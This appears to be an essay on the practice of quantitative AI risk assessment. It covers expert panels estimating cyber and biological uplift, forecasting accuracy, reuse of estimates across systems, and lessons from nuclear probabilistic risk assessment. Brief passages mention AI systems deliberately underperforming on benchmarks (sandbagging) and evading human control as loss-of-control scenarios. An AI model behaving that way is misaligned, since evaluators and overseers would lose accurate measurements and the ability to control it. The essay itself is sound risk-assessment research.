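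*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert initially put the annual risk at 0.3%, but raised it to 1.5% if AI systems had several hypothetical capabilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Leading AI systems have since outperformed expert virologists on a test of this sort, so part of the hypothetical has come true.

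The fivefold increase is the sort of uplift estimate that a risk model requires, and it came from 68 well-chosen people, a panel several times larger than SaferAI's. But it is nearly impossible to check the estimate or tell which panelists were right. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. At the higher rate, it would take about 200 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

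In the persuasion tournament, too, superforecasters mostly gave lower biological risks than specialists did. The exception was a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen, for which Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports medians of 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for specialists. Both groups could consult a long history of natural pandemics. They disagreed more about engineered pandemics, which have almost no history to consult.

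### Two panels and one attack step

A single step of a cyber attack looks easier to estimate. SaferAI tried this in March 2025, before it built the nine risk models. In the scenario, a criminal group tricks someone at a large American company into letting it in, and then has to create and install working malware. Forecasters in an earlier project had put the chance of success at this step at 25% without AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much AI would raise that chance.

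The organisers invited twenty people who knew both cybersecurity and AI, and eleven accepted. Two of the eleven could not attend, and two more left halfway through the two-hour workshop. Two of the seven who finished had misunderstood the question, so the organisers discarded their answers and were left with five complete sets.

The experts worked in two groups. For each of five Cybench puzzles, they assumed it was the hardest one the AI system could solve, as in the later ransomware study. They had fifteen minutes per puzzle to read, estimate, discuss and revise. These are the average revised estimates for the first four puzzles, calculated from the answers Murray and colleagues published.

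| Puzzle | Time taken by the fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

The gap between the groups' estimates grows from one percentage point to 25. Group A thought that an AI system able to solve the fourth puzzle would raise the criminals' chances by 33 percentage points from the baseline of 25%, and Group B thought it would raise them by eight. By then, three people were answering in Group A and two in Group B.

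Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a system that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that malware development is messier than solving puzzles, and that using an AI system well is itself a rare skill. So the experts disagreed mostly about what AI changes in practice, and no test exists for the ability to judge that. Both members of Group B settled on 33% for the fourth puzzle. If SaferAI had run only that group, the result would have looked like a firm expert consensus.

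Discussion corrected some errors. One participant lowered an estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75%, three times the baseline, to 30%. But discussion within the groups couldn't show which group was right, and nobody has since measured the actual uplift. The workshop was too short and small to show that experts in general are this far apart, but it shows that people selected for knowing both subjects, the ideal according to the 2026 workshop, can still differ fourfold on the uplift at one step. It is still unknown whether superforecasters would do better on technical steps like this one, because neither the persuasion tournament nor the Good Judgment Project tested them on any.

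### What a panel of 272 adds

The opposite strategy is to ask many more people and worry less about their forecasting records. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The panel estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to AI-enabled weapons, was to cause harm of various sizes by late 2030. For 18 of them, it put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 10% or higher if developers and governments carry on as they are.

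This breadth allows comparisons that a panel of five could not support, such as whether specialists worry more about weapons or about unemployment. But a large sample removes only some kinds of error. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar specialists. If the specialists share a bias, asking another thousand would narrow the interval around the wrong number. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They add that small changes to their definitions of the harm levels could move some risks across the 10% line.

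Unlike forecasts of extinction, these can be partly checked. Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at more than 5% imply that, on average, at least two of the 24 should cause a catastrophe by late 2030. It will be some evidence against the panel if none does, and strong evidence if ten do. The check will be rough because a single disaster could fall under several headings, and judges may disagree about intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, which the definition of catastrophe includes. It would also be more useful for assessing the panel as a whole than for deciding which of the 272 people to invite next time.

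### The case against forecasting AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of panellists. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number it cannot justify to a reasonable sceptic. In their view, a probability can be justified only by appeal to similar past events, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's record, and none of these can justify an estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction.

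Past events help in estimating a risk if they resemble the event being forecast. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate might be 20% higher or lower with a different set of drivers, but that is accurate enough for insurance. Political events are less alike, but a forecaster could still treat a country's exit from the euro as one of many failed negotiations. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The near-agreement on natural pandemics and the disagreement on risks without similar past events fit their view.

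A good enough theory can make up for a lack of past events. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. A risk model is a modest theory, but its structure is a matter of judgement, as the dispute between SaferAI and Fabien Roger showed.

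That leaves the forecaster's record. Besides the lack of similar events, Narayanan and Kapoor see a mathematical obstacle. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. The first always reports it. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every very small risk. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The argument then runs as follows:

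1. The second forecaster goes wrong on only one question in a hundred.
2. On those questions, her error worsens her Brier score by about 0.01², or one part in ten thousand.
3. Averaged over all her questions, the loss is about one part in a million.
4. Luck makes scores vary far more than this, with a variance of about 0.1 per question. Over N questions, the average still varies by about √(0.1/N).
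5. For luck to shrink well below one part in a million, N has to be around a trillion.

With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the number is around a hundred million. They conclude that, either way, nobody could detect the exaggeration from a track record.

The trillion figure depends heavily on the set-up, however. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out, and the number falls to roughly a hundred thousand. Organisers can also ask only about rare events. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events expects about three to happen. If none does, then by her own figures the chance of that result was only 5%. So a few hundred questions can expose a habit of saying 1% when the true chance is one in a million.

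This weakens the mathematical argument, but the objection still applies to forecasts of AI extinction. Whatever scoring rule one uses, checking those forecasts requires outcomes from similar events, and there are no 300 unrelated events that resemble AI extinction. Someone who accurately forecasts rare floods and bankruptcies may still know nothing about superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rules out an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restricting AI development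 is unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a principle about how governments should use their power, so people can reject it and still accept everything the essay says about forecasting.

### Extinction and a single attack step

The critique applies much less to the estimates in a cyber risk model. Many intrusions have already happened, so there are similar past events, even if the records are patchy. The probabilities are also far from zero. Suppose a panel must judge whether an AI system raises criminals' chance of breaking into a network from 60% to 75%. About 60 observed attempts would usually be enough to tell these values apart. Organisers could recruit teams of the right skill, give them the system and a practice network, and count how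 often they break in. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, where a forecaster's track record can show skill, and they recommend measuring how people do their jobs with and without AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute has already tried something similar in biology. An organisation called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps novices with laboratory work. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how superforecasters and experts predicted the results while the trial was under way, and stated in advance how various results would change their estimates of biological risk. After they had seen the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together. In the persuasion tournament, argument alone had changed few minds. This agreement doesn't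 show that the estimates were accurate, and some participants may simply have followed the others. But predictions about a trial can be scored within months, and repeated trials would gradually build a record of each forecaster's accuracy on the kind of question a risk panel asks.

Such a record would cover only the technical steps of a risk model. For factors that no trial can measure, such as the number of attackers, and for catastrophes without precedent, Jackson and colleagues suggest checks on the risk model itself. Assessors can vary each input to see how much the result changes, or validate one component at a time. If the result hardly depends on some factor, a poor estimate of it matters little. Assessors can use these checks to find where good judgement matters most, but not to identify who has it.

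This changes what the second premise can claim. For factors that trials can test, organisers could measure E, the number of qualified people in the earlier inequality, by giving several hundred cybersecurity specialists and forecasters the same questions about forthcoming trials and counting how many did well. Nobody has done this, so the present evidence of a shortage consists of declined invitations and practitioners' impressions. For factors without observable outcomes, nobody can score the estimates, so E cannot be measured and the skill cannot be shown to be rare. The true shortage could be worse than it looks if many respected experts estimate badly, or milder if people whom nobody thinks of inviting would do just as well. Until someone runs the test, organisers have to choose panellists by reputation, and they run short of people who have the right reputation and are willing to give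 up the time.

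## How many assessments are needed and how far one can be reused

The argument's third premise is that the world needs more assessments than qualified people can carry out. The number it needs depends on what counts as one assessment.

### What counts as one assessment

An AI system is a trained network, called the AI model, together with its tools, its interface and the software that runs it. Jackson and colleagues use the system as their unit of assessment because most risk models would assess the whole system. A model that only produces text can explain how to break into a company's computers, while the same model with access to a command line might carry out part of the break-in. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier systems vary with prompting, connected tools and other software. One AI model can therefore become several systems, and each system can have several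 deployments, such as a public chatbot and a version for vetted security firms.

The unit of assessment affects how many experts are needed. Suppose each scenario needs its own human panel, and cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control each need nine scenarios, as many as SaferAI modelled for cyber attack. That makes 27 panels, or 243 places at nine people each. If people accepted at the same rate as in the ransomware study (nine out of 43), organisers would have to send about 1,160 invitations. Nine scenarios per domain is a guess, because the field has no objective criterion for how many are enough, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

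The next table shows what happens if each unit gets its own 27 panels. The numbers of AI models, systems and deployments are invented.

| What gets its own assessment | Assessments per year | Panels per year |
|---|---|---|
| The set of scenarios, once for all AI systems | 1 | 27 |
| Each new AI model | 10 | 270 |
| Each new AI system (every model with and without tools) | 20 | 540 |
| Each deployment (five per system) | 100 | 2,700 |
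| Each deployment, and again after new evidence | 200 | 5,400 |

Twenty new systems a year is plausible. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and one or two systems a year from each would make 16 to 32, though not all the developers work at the frontier.

Assessing 20 systems separately would take 540 panels with 4,860 places. If each specialist sat on four panels a year, organisers would need 1,215 people, or 405 in each domain. Four panels a year is a lot to ask, since Murray and colleagues say in their methodology paper that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. If it is right to count each system separately, the third premise is hard to deny.

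But for misuse, this way of counting repeats much of the same work. The criminals and small companies involved are largely the same whichever AI system is assessed. Systems differ mainly in how capable they are and who can use them, so most of what a ransomware panel knows about ransomware applies to all of them. Criminals can also choose among the systems they can reach, so a new system that is weaker than its rivals and no easier to get may add almost no danger.

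### How one elicitation can serve many systems

For this reason, SaferAI had its ransomware panel give estimates for five capability levels instead of for a particular product. To assess a new system, evaluators run the benchmark, find the matching level, look up the panel's estimate for every factor at that level, and combine the estimates in the simulation.

Suppose the panel put the chance of initial access at 62%, 66%, 75%, 84% and 90% for the five levels (invented values). A system at the third level gets 75%. If its successor reaches the fourth level, assessors can assign it 84% without reconvening the panel. They can also interpolate between levels, or cover a whole market in one calculation by entering a mixture in which some attackers use a strong system and others a weak one.

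Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks as risk indicators because developers can run them cheaply on every new system. Uplift studies compare people's performance with and without AI, and in red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. Both methods are more direct and comprehensive than benchmarks, but their results apply to one AI system and soon go out of date.

With reuse, the number of panels no longer depends on the number of systems. It depends on how long the estimates stay valid:

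panels per year = 27 × 12 / lifetime in months

| Lifetime of the estimates | Panels per year | Places | People, at four panels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 27 | 243 | 61 |
| 6 months | 54 | 486 | 122 |
| 3 months | 108 | 972 | 243 |
| No reuse, 20 systems a year | 540 | 4,860 | 1,215 |

Reuse saves expert time even if the estimates expire quickly. Sharing one set of estimates across 20 systems would take as many panels as assessing each system separately only if the estimates expired every 18 days. But a panel takes about eight weeks, so if its estimates expire three months after it starts, they are usable for only about five weeks.

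### From a benchmark score to a capability level

Finding the right level for a new system is hard because AI systems do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. In the cyber report by Murray and colleagues, the best BountyBench result they knew of in October 2025 came from a version of OpenAI's o3, which solved five tasks. These were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest.

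The risk model takes one hardest task as its input and treats every easier task as solved too. SaferAI therefore added up the ranks of the five tasks the system had solved, which gives 113, then counted up from the easiest task while the sum of the ranks stayed below 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks sum to 105, and including the 15th would bring the total to 120, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve those 14 and nothing harder. The system had solved only two of them, plus three much harder tasks. The risk model therefore understates how much the system would help a criminal with a problem like number 41.

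With only five levels, rounding adds another error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 20 of the 37 Cybench tasks that its developer, Anthropic, ran. SaferAI counted the remaining tasks as failures and placed the system at a task that the fastest human team took 45 minutes to solve. The human panel had given no estimates for that task, so SaferAI used the panel's estimates for the nearest easier task it had considered, which took 11 minutes. Interpolation or more levels would reduce this error, but each extra level requires another ten estimates per panellist in each round.

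Someone also has to keep running the benchmarks on new systems. When SaferAI did this work, Cybench's public leaderboard still listed o3-mini first at 22.5%, less than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. BountyBench's leaderboard had no results for the newest systems either. Reuse therefore replaces a panel with a benchmark run for each new system, which takes far fewer resources and needs no specialist in crime.

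### When the benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. SaferAI deliberately chose benchmarks that were far from saturated, but Cybench scores were rising quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted.

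The last increase was 35 percentage points in about eight months. At that pace, scores would rise the remaining 45 points in another ten months, by about August 2026. This straight-line forecast is crude, and the scores come from slightly different sets of tasks, but it suggests that the Cybench part of a mapping published in December 2025 may no longer be useful within a year. Before using it on a system from late 2026, assessors should check that the system still fails some of the hardest tasks. BountyBench scores had more room to rise, since the highest known score in October 2025 was 12.5%, but the missing results mean that the true figure was probably higher.

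The panel's top Cybench level is the 38th of 42 tasks. Any system that reliably solves this task gets the same estimates, however capable it is. If the panel's estimates for that level are correct, they are minimums for stronger systems. A minimum can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough.

When a benchmark saturates, the scenario, the attack steps and the baseline remain valid, so organisers only need a harder benchmark and estimates for the new levels. Adding two levels to the ransomware scenario would take 20 estimates per panellist per round instead of 50. Eventually, Murray and colleagues hope to combine several benchmarks into one underlying measure of capability. If panellists gave estimates for levels of that measure, evaluators could replace a saturated benchmark without a new panel, as long as they could place old and new tasks on the same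 scale.

Reuse also spreads measurement errors. Developers may train a system on the benchmark's tasks, which inflates its score. Evaluators may fail to bring out the system's full ability, or the system may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). A score that is too low leads to underestimates in every risk model that relies on it. Separate panels using separate evidence would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

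### What changes while the score stays the same

A mapping can also become wrong because crime changes, even if the benchmark still works. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them. If criminals drop the encryption step, which succeeds 80% of the time in SaferAI's baseline, the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 6.4% to 8.0% without any change in AI. A modeller can delete the step in a minute, but someone who knows extortion must then judge whether victims pay as often when their computers still work, and how much less they spend on recovery.

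Better defences would have the opposite effect. If small companies begin to fix software flaws within hours, the chance of initial access falls at every capability level, and all five of the panel's estimates become too high. Modellers could include defenders' responses in the risk model, or simulate attackers and defenders as separate agents. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling such responses adds many more quantities to estimate. The alternative is to keep the risk model simple and static, and update it often.

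New kinds of attack are harder to assess because they have no baseline. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium-processing plant. There are currently no such attackers or attempts, so experts have to invent absolute numbers instead of estimating how much AI would raise today's figures. The scenarios will also omit any attack that nobody has thought of. SaferAI accepted a bias towards familiar attacks because it expected novel ones to make up a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That expectation has to be checked again after the 12 months.

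Safeguards differ between systems with the same score, but assessors can account for this without a new panel. Murray and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that attackers have full access to the AI and multiplying by the probability that they get it. In the earlier ransomware example, AI raised the expected damage from $102 million to $175 million a year. If safeguards stop four groups out of five from getting any help, only a fifth of that $73 million increase remains, and the expected damage is about $117 million. The probability of access would have to come from tests of each system, with a separate figure for each type of attacker, because a state hacking unit will get past safeguards more often than an amateur. Five types of attacker and 20 systems would require 100 figures a year, which is real work but much less than 540 panels.

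The link between benchmark and attack may also have been weak from the start. Some panellists thought that a BountyBench task involving a flaw in the web server Gunicorn resembled a real break-in more closely than a task ranked as harder. If so, a system that solves the Gunicorn task might help criminals more than one that solves only the task ranked as harder. Assessing more systems with the same mapping doesn't average out such an error, because it affects all of them.

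### Keeping a risk model up to date

The workshop participants discussed three ways to make this maintenance manageable. One is to share components between risk models, such as attack steps, types of attacker and recurring risk factors. Two of SaferAI's risk models could be linked in this way. One covers criminals who break into companies and sell the access, but SaferAI could only roughly estimate the harm the buyers go on to cause. Murray and colleagues suggest connecting it to the ransomware model, which describes such an attack in detail.

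Sharing assessments requires common definitions and someone to maintain them. The ATT&CK catalogue provides a starting point for cyber attacks, but Jackson and colleagues report that no equivalent exists for biological weapons or loss of control. An assessment's structure is easier to share than its numbers, because a state unit moving through a power company's network and a gang moving through a small firm's may use the same tactic with very different chances of success.

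Another proposal is to log the assumptions behind each value, the evidence for them and how confident the assessors are. Suppose police reports describe many new ransomware groups succeeding without an established brand, contrary to what some panellists assumed. The maintainers can then look up which estimates relied on that assumption and ask the panel about only those. Without a log, they would have to reread all the panellists' reasons or start again. Threat intelligence, incident databases and records of how people use AI systems could reveal wrong assumptions, though the maintainers may not have access to the usage records.

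The participants also discussed when to update. They did not agree on a frequency, but generally thought that new evidence should trigger updates, and not the calendar alone. With fixed dates only, a risk model can be badly out of date in a period of rapid change, while assessors waste effort on it when little has happened. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop, in case nobody notices a trigger. The amount of expert work depends on what has changed:

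| Event | What to revise | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| A new system scores within the panel's range | Capability level | Evaluators |
| A new system solves the hardest task | Benchmark and estimates for higher levels | Panel, for the affected factors |
| A developer strengthens its safeguards | Chance of access | Testers |
| Criminals drop or add a step | Attack steps and baseline | Modeller and specialist reviewer, perhaps the panel |
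| A new kind of attack appears | A new risk model | Modeller, reviewer and full panel |

A failed prediction is another reason to update a risk model. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly records show no increase, its builders should review the estimates and the choice of factors. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts many more ransomware attacks per group once AI systems saturate BountyBench, an increase that security firms should be able to see. However, they may struggle to explain what they see because AI capabilities and criminal behaviour are changing at the same time.

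### Many assessments or a few maintained ones

Assessing misuse mainly requires a few risk models that someone maintains. If the estimates last six months, 122 specialists could keep all 27 scenarios up to date, about a tenth of the number that separate assessments would require. That is still far more than the nine people SaferAI recruited, and the work would be continuous. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models with different structures for the same risk, because agreement between them justifies more confidence. Using three per scenario could triple the number of panels. It is unknown whether enough people exist for this, but the number of AI systems no longer supports the third premise.

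Estimates of loss-of-control risk may be harder to reuse. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no baseline without AI, since the AI system itself causes the harm. Two systems with the same benchmark scores are nearly interchangeable for a criminal, but one may be much more likely than the other to evade human control. An estimate made for one system may therefore be wrong for the other.

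Suppose each of the 20 new systems needs its own panel for each of the nine loss-of-control scenarios, and each of the 18 misuse scenarios needs a new panel twice a year. The total is 180 + 36 = 216 panels, which would take 486 people if each served on four. Loss-of-control scenarios would account for five sixths of the panels. Reducing the number of panels for these scenarios would require a reliable measure of a system's tendency to evade control. A panel could then estimate the risk once for each level of that tendency, as SaferAI's panel did for levels of hacking ability.

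## Increasing the number of qualified people

On the assumptions used so far, keeping 27 risk models up to date would take between 122 and 486 panellists, but SaferAI managed to recruit only nine. If that shortage is permanent, the argument's fourth premise is half proved. The closest precedent is nuclear engineering, where almost nobody could do a probabilistic risk assessment at first, but there were eventually enough people to assess every American reactor.

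### How nuclear risk assessment spread

In 1953 the statistics director at Hanford, the plutonium works that General Electric ran for the US government, proposed a way to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster. Analysts would examine each small malfunction in the chain leading to the disaster, then combine the results. Eight months later the company realised it couldn't get realistic figures. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives several reasons. Nobody could imagine all the ways a reactor might fail, and the failure records did not suit the calculation. General Electric also had statisticians who knew nothing about reactors and engineers who knew nothing about statistics, a split much like the one between forecasters and domain experts in AI.

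In the 1960s a contractor estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion. Officials rejected these figures as impossibly optimistic. They blamed the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures, such as when one bad maintenance procedure disables two pumps at once.

The first full study began in the summer of 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering. He warned that the results might be inaccurate because data were scarce, and the official who recruited him replied that they might have to learn by trying. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the work lasted three years, involved 60 people and 70 person-years, and cost about $4 million. The team examined two reactors in detail, or 35 person-years per reactor, though much of that time must have gone into developing the method.

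Seven reviewers under the physicist Hal Lewis spent a year reviewing the study and reported in September 1978. They praised the method but found that the team had underestimated its uncertainties and that the executive summary claimed far too much. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and, in a policy statement, called the original peer review inadequate.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant. Safety work had focused on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were a bigger danger. The team had not foreseen the exact sequence, in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. Even so, both official investigations of the accident recommended wider use of PRA.

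Demand then grew faster than the supply of analysts. GAO's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a report by Congress's audit office, counted at least 18 further plant studies between 1975 and 1983. A comprehensive study could cost the plant's owner several million dollars and take two years. The NRC spent $200,000 to $600,000 reviewing each of four major studies, and each review took from nine months to more than a year and a half. Officials told the auditors that a lack of trained staff and standard procedures had held them back. By 1985 both problems were easing, partly because the NRC's staff and contractors had received training and gained experience. EPRI, the power companies' research institute, had also run workshops in probabilistic analysis for the companies' employees.

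In 1988 the NRC asked the owners of all American plants, with more than 100 reactors between them, to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. Nearly all of them used PRA. Two years later the commission published NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that drew on 15 years of new data. Bartel reports that its results resembled those of the 1975 study, but showed the plants to be somewhat safer. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more widely, and it issued guides in 1998 and 2004. The second explains how to judge whether a PRA is good enough, using industry standards and peer review. The commission's analysts also developed standardised risk models of the plants, so they did not have to build a new model for each question.

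The shortage was therefore temporary but long. The 2004 guide came twenty-nine years after the Reactor Safety Study, although much of the growth in expertise came in the first ten of those years. In the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock warns that the eventual success makes this history look inevitable and hides decades of frustration before 1972.

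Having more analysts did not make their final estimates agree either. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* of 1984 concludes that two analysts using the same data, models and assumptions could still differ by a factor of three or more in their estimates of how often a reactor core would melt. GAO advised the commission not to base decisions mainly on the final numbers. Analysts were better at finding weak points, such as two electrical relays at one plant, either of which could have disabled an emergency power system if it failed.

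### What nuclear engineers had and AI assessors lack

A reactor runs for decades with much the same pumps and pipes, so a risk assessment that takes two years is still useful when analysts finish it. The benchmarks behind an AI risk model may stay useful for less than a year. Taking ten years to train an analyst would be acceptable for reactors, but many generations of AI systems would appear in that time.

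Nuclear analysts also had failure data. Pumps and valves fail often enough for records to show the rate, and each year of operation adds more data. The NRC's reference document rates these data as fairly good for frequent events and poor for events rarer than once in 1,000 reactor-years. AI assessors have no comparable records.

The reference document, however, calls the risk of sabotage difficult to quantify, because nobody knew how often people would attempt it or how likely they were to succeed. Attempts and chances of success are also what SaferAI's panellists had to estimate. Nuclear PRA matured largely by working on accidents, so its history is weak evidence of how fast people can learn to estimate the behaviour of attackers.

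Finally, reactor owners had reasons to pay for PRAs. The NRC could demand one from anyone applying for a licence for a new plant. A PRA could also save them money. After Three Mile Island, the owner of the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan calculated that meeting all the new requirements would cost more than the plant could earn in its remaining life. It offered to carry out a PRA and fix the prominent weaknesses, as far as it could afford to, instead of meeting some of these requirements. AI developers have no such incentive. A few state laws require audits of some of them, but no regulator offers to waive expensive rules in return for a good quantitative assessment.

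AI assessors have some advantages over Rasmussen's team. They can use a method that he had to develop, and they can test an AI system thousands of times, whereas his team could not repeatedly melt down reactors. They may also need less labour. If a human panel takes 225 hours, the higher of the two earlier estimates, running all 27 panels twice a year takes about 12,000 hours. That is roughly seven person-years, a tenth of what the Reactor Safety Study took, though it excludes the workshops and the work of building the risk models.

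### What training does for forecasters and specialists

The Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that identified the superforecasters, randomly assigned some participants to a course that took less than an hour. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Over four years of the tournament, it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters.

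This is a large improvement for an hour of training, but a 10% gain would close only a little over a fifth of the gap between untrained individuals and superforecasters in the first week of a question.

Teamwork helped more, especially over time. Ordinary teams with training did 13% better than untrained individuals in the first week and 38% better in the last. Training alone had a much smaller effect, so most of the advantage in the last week probably came from teammates sharing news and correcting one another.

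Specialists in a hazard need a different kind of practice, called a calibration exercise. An expert answers questions with known answers by giving, for each one, a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. About 18 out of 20 ranges should contain it. If only 11 do, her ranges are too narrow, and she can widen them on the next set. A well-calibrated expert has only about a 4% chance of getting 15 or fewer, so bad luck alone would rarely produce a score that low.

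People quickly learn to judge probabilities better. In 1980 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. But the skill carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. Practice questions for a ransomware panel should therefore resemble the real ones, such as how many days companies took to fix a certain flaw.

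A practice round could also reduce the number of estimates that organisers discard. If a trial question had exposed the misunderstandings in SaferAI's malware workshop, the organisers could have used seven sets of answers instead of five. But neither kind of training teaches a forecaster how ransomware groups work or a virologist what a new AI system can do. Training helps organisers make better use of the people who already have this knowledge, but it doesn't add to their number.

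### When many ordinary forecasters can replace a few excellent ones

Averaging people's estimates works because their errors partly cancel. Suppose an ordinary forecaster typically misses the true probability by 20 percentage points, and an excellent forecaster by 8. If the ordinary forecasters err independently, the typical error of their average is 20 divided by the square root of their number. The average of seven ordinary forecasters therefore typically misses by about 7.6 points, slightly less than the excellent forecaster.

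This stops working if they share an error. The typical error of the average is then

error² = shared error² + individual error² / number of forecasters

The last column below assumes a shared error of 10 points and an individual error of about 17, which together give the same 20 points for one person.

| Forecasters | Typical error if all errors are independent | Typical error if 10 points are shared |
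|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.1 |

Even a million ordinary forecasters who share the error would not match the excellent one. Generalists estimating a technical attack are likely to share errors because they read the same news reports and may all assume, for example, that malware is harder to write than it is. The survey of 272 AI specialists has the same weakness.

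Adding panellists reduces the effect of individual errors, while training can reduce errors that panellists share, such as ignoring how often similar attacks succeeded in the past. Shared errors can also be reduced by recruiting panellists with different backgrounds, or by having them estimate alone before they talk, as the Delphi method requires.

Organisers can also gain accuracy from the way they combine the answers. Suppose a malware analyst and a former ransom negotiator both start from even odds and, for unrelated reasons, both arrive at 70%. Each has evidence that favours the event by 7 to 3, and together the two pieces favour it by 49 to 9, or 84%. The plain average would still be 70%. For this reason, the Good Judgment Project pushed its combined forecasts towards 0 or 100%. Organisers need to know why their panellists agree before they make this adjustment, because if the two had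 read the same report, 70% would be right and the adjusted forecast would be too high.

### Hiring panellists instead of inviting them

SaferAI asked busy specialists for a few days each. Rasmussen's study took 70 person-years of work from a team of 60, so it must have been the main job of many members for a year or more. Getting more hours from each qualified person may be quicker than training more people.

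Suppose an institute replaces the 122 occasional panellists with 27 part-time specialists, nine for each of the three hazards. Each hazard needs 18 panels a year if the estimates last six months. At 25 hours per panel, a specialist who sits on all 18 works 450 hours, or about a quarter of a working year. If a full-time specialist costs $300,000 a year, the panellists would cost about $2 million a year in total.

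Under this arrangement, the same nine people would estimate every scenario for their hazard, so any error they share would affect every estimate. They might also lose touch with current practice if they stopped defending networks or running laboratories, which is a reason to keep the job part-time and replace some of them each year. The arrangement would not help much with loss of control if every AI system needs its own panels, because each of the nine would have to sit on 180 panels a year. That would take each person 4,500 hours, more than twice a full working year.

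### The people who test AI systems

The number of people who examine AI systems professionally is growing, but most of them are evaluators, not risk estimators. Evaluators test what a system can do, whether it behaves as intended, or how well its developer's safeguards work. A risk estimator uses such results to judge how many more attacks will succeed. For example, an evaluator might report that a system outperforms virologists at troubleshooting experiments. To turn this into a probability of an epidemic, a risk estimator has to know who would try to cause one and what usually stops them.

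In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very hard to make test results informative outside the setting of the test. More evaluators would produce better and more frequent risk indicators, which might leave panels with less to estimate by judgment. But more evaluators would not by themselves increase the number of people who can make those judgments.

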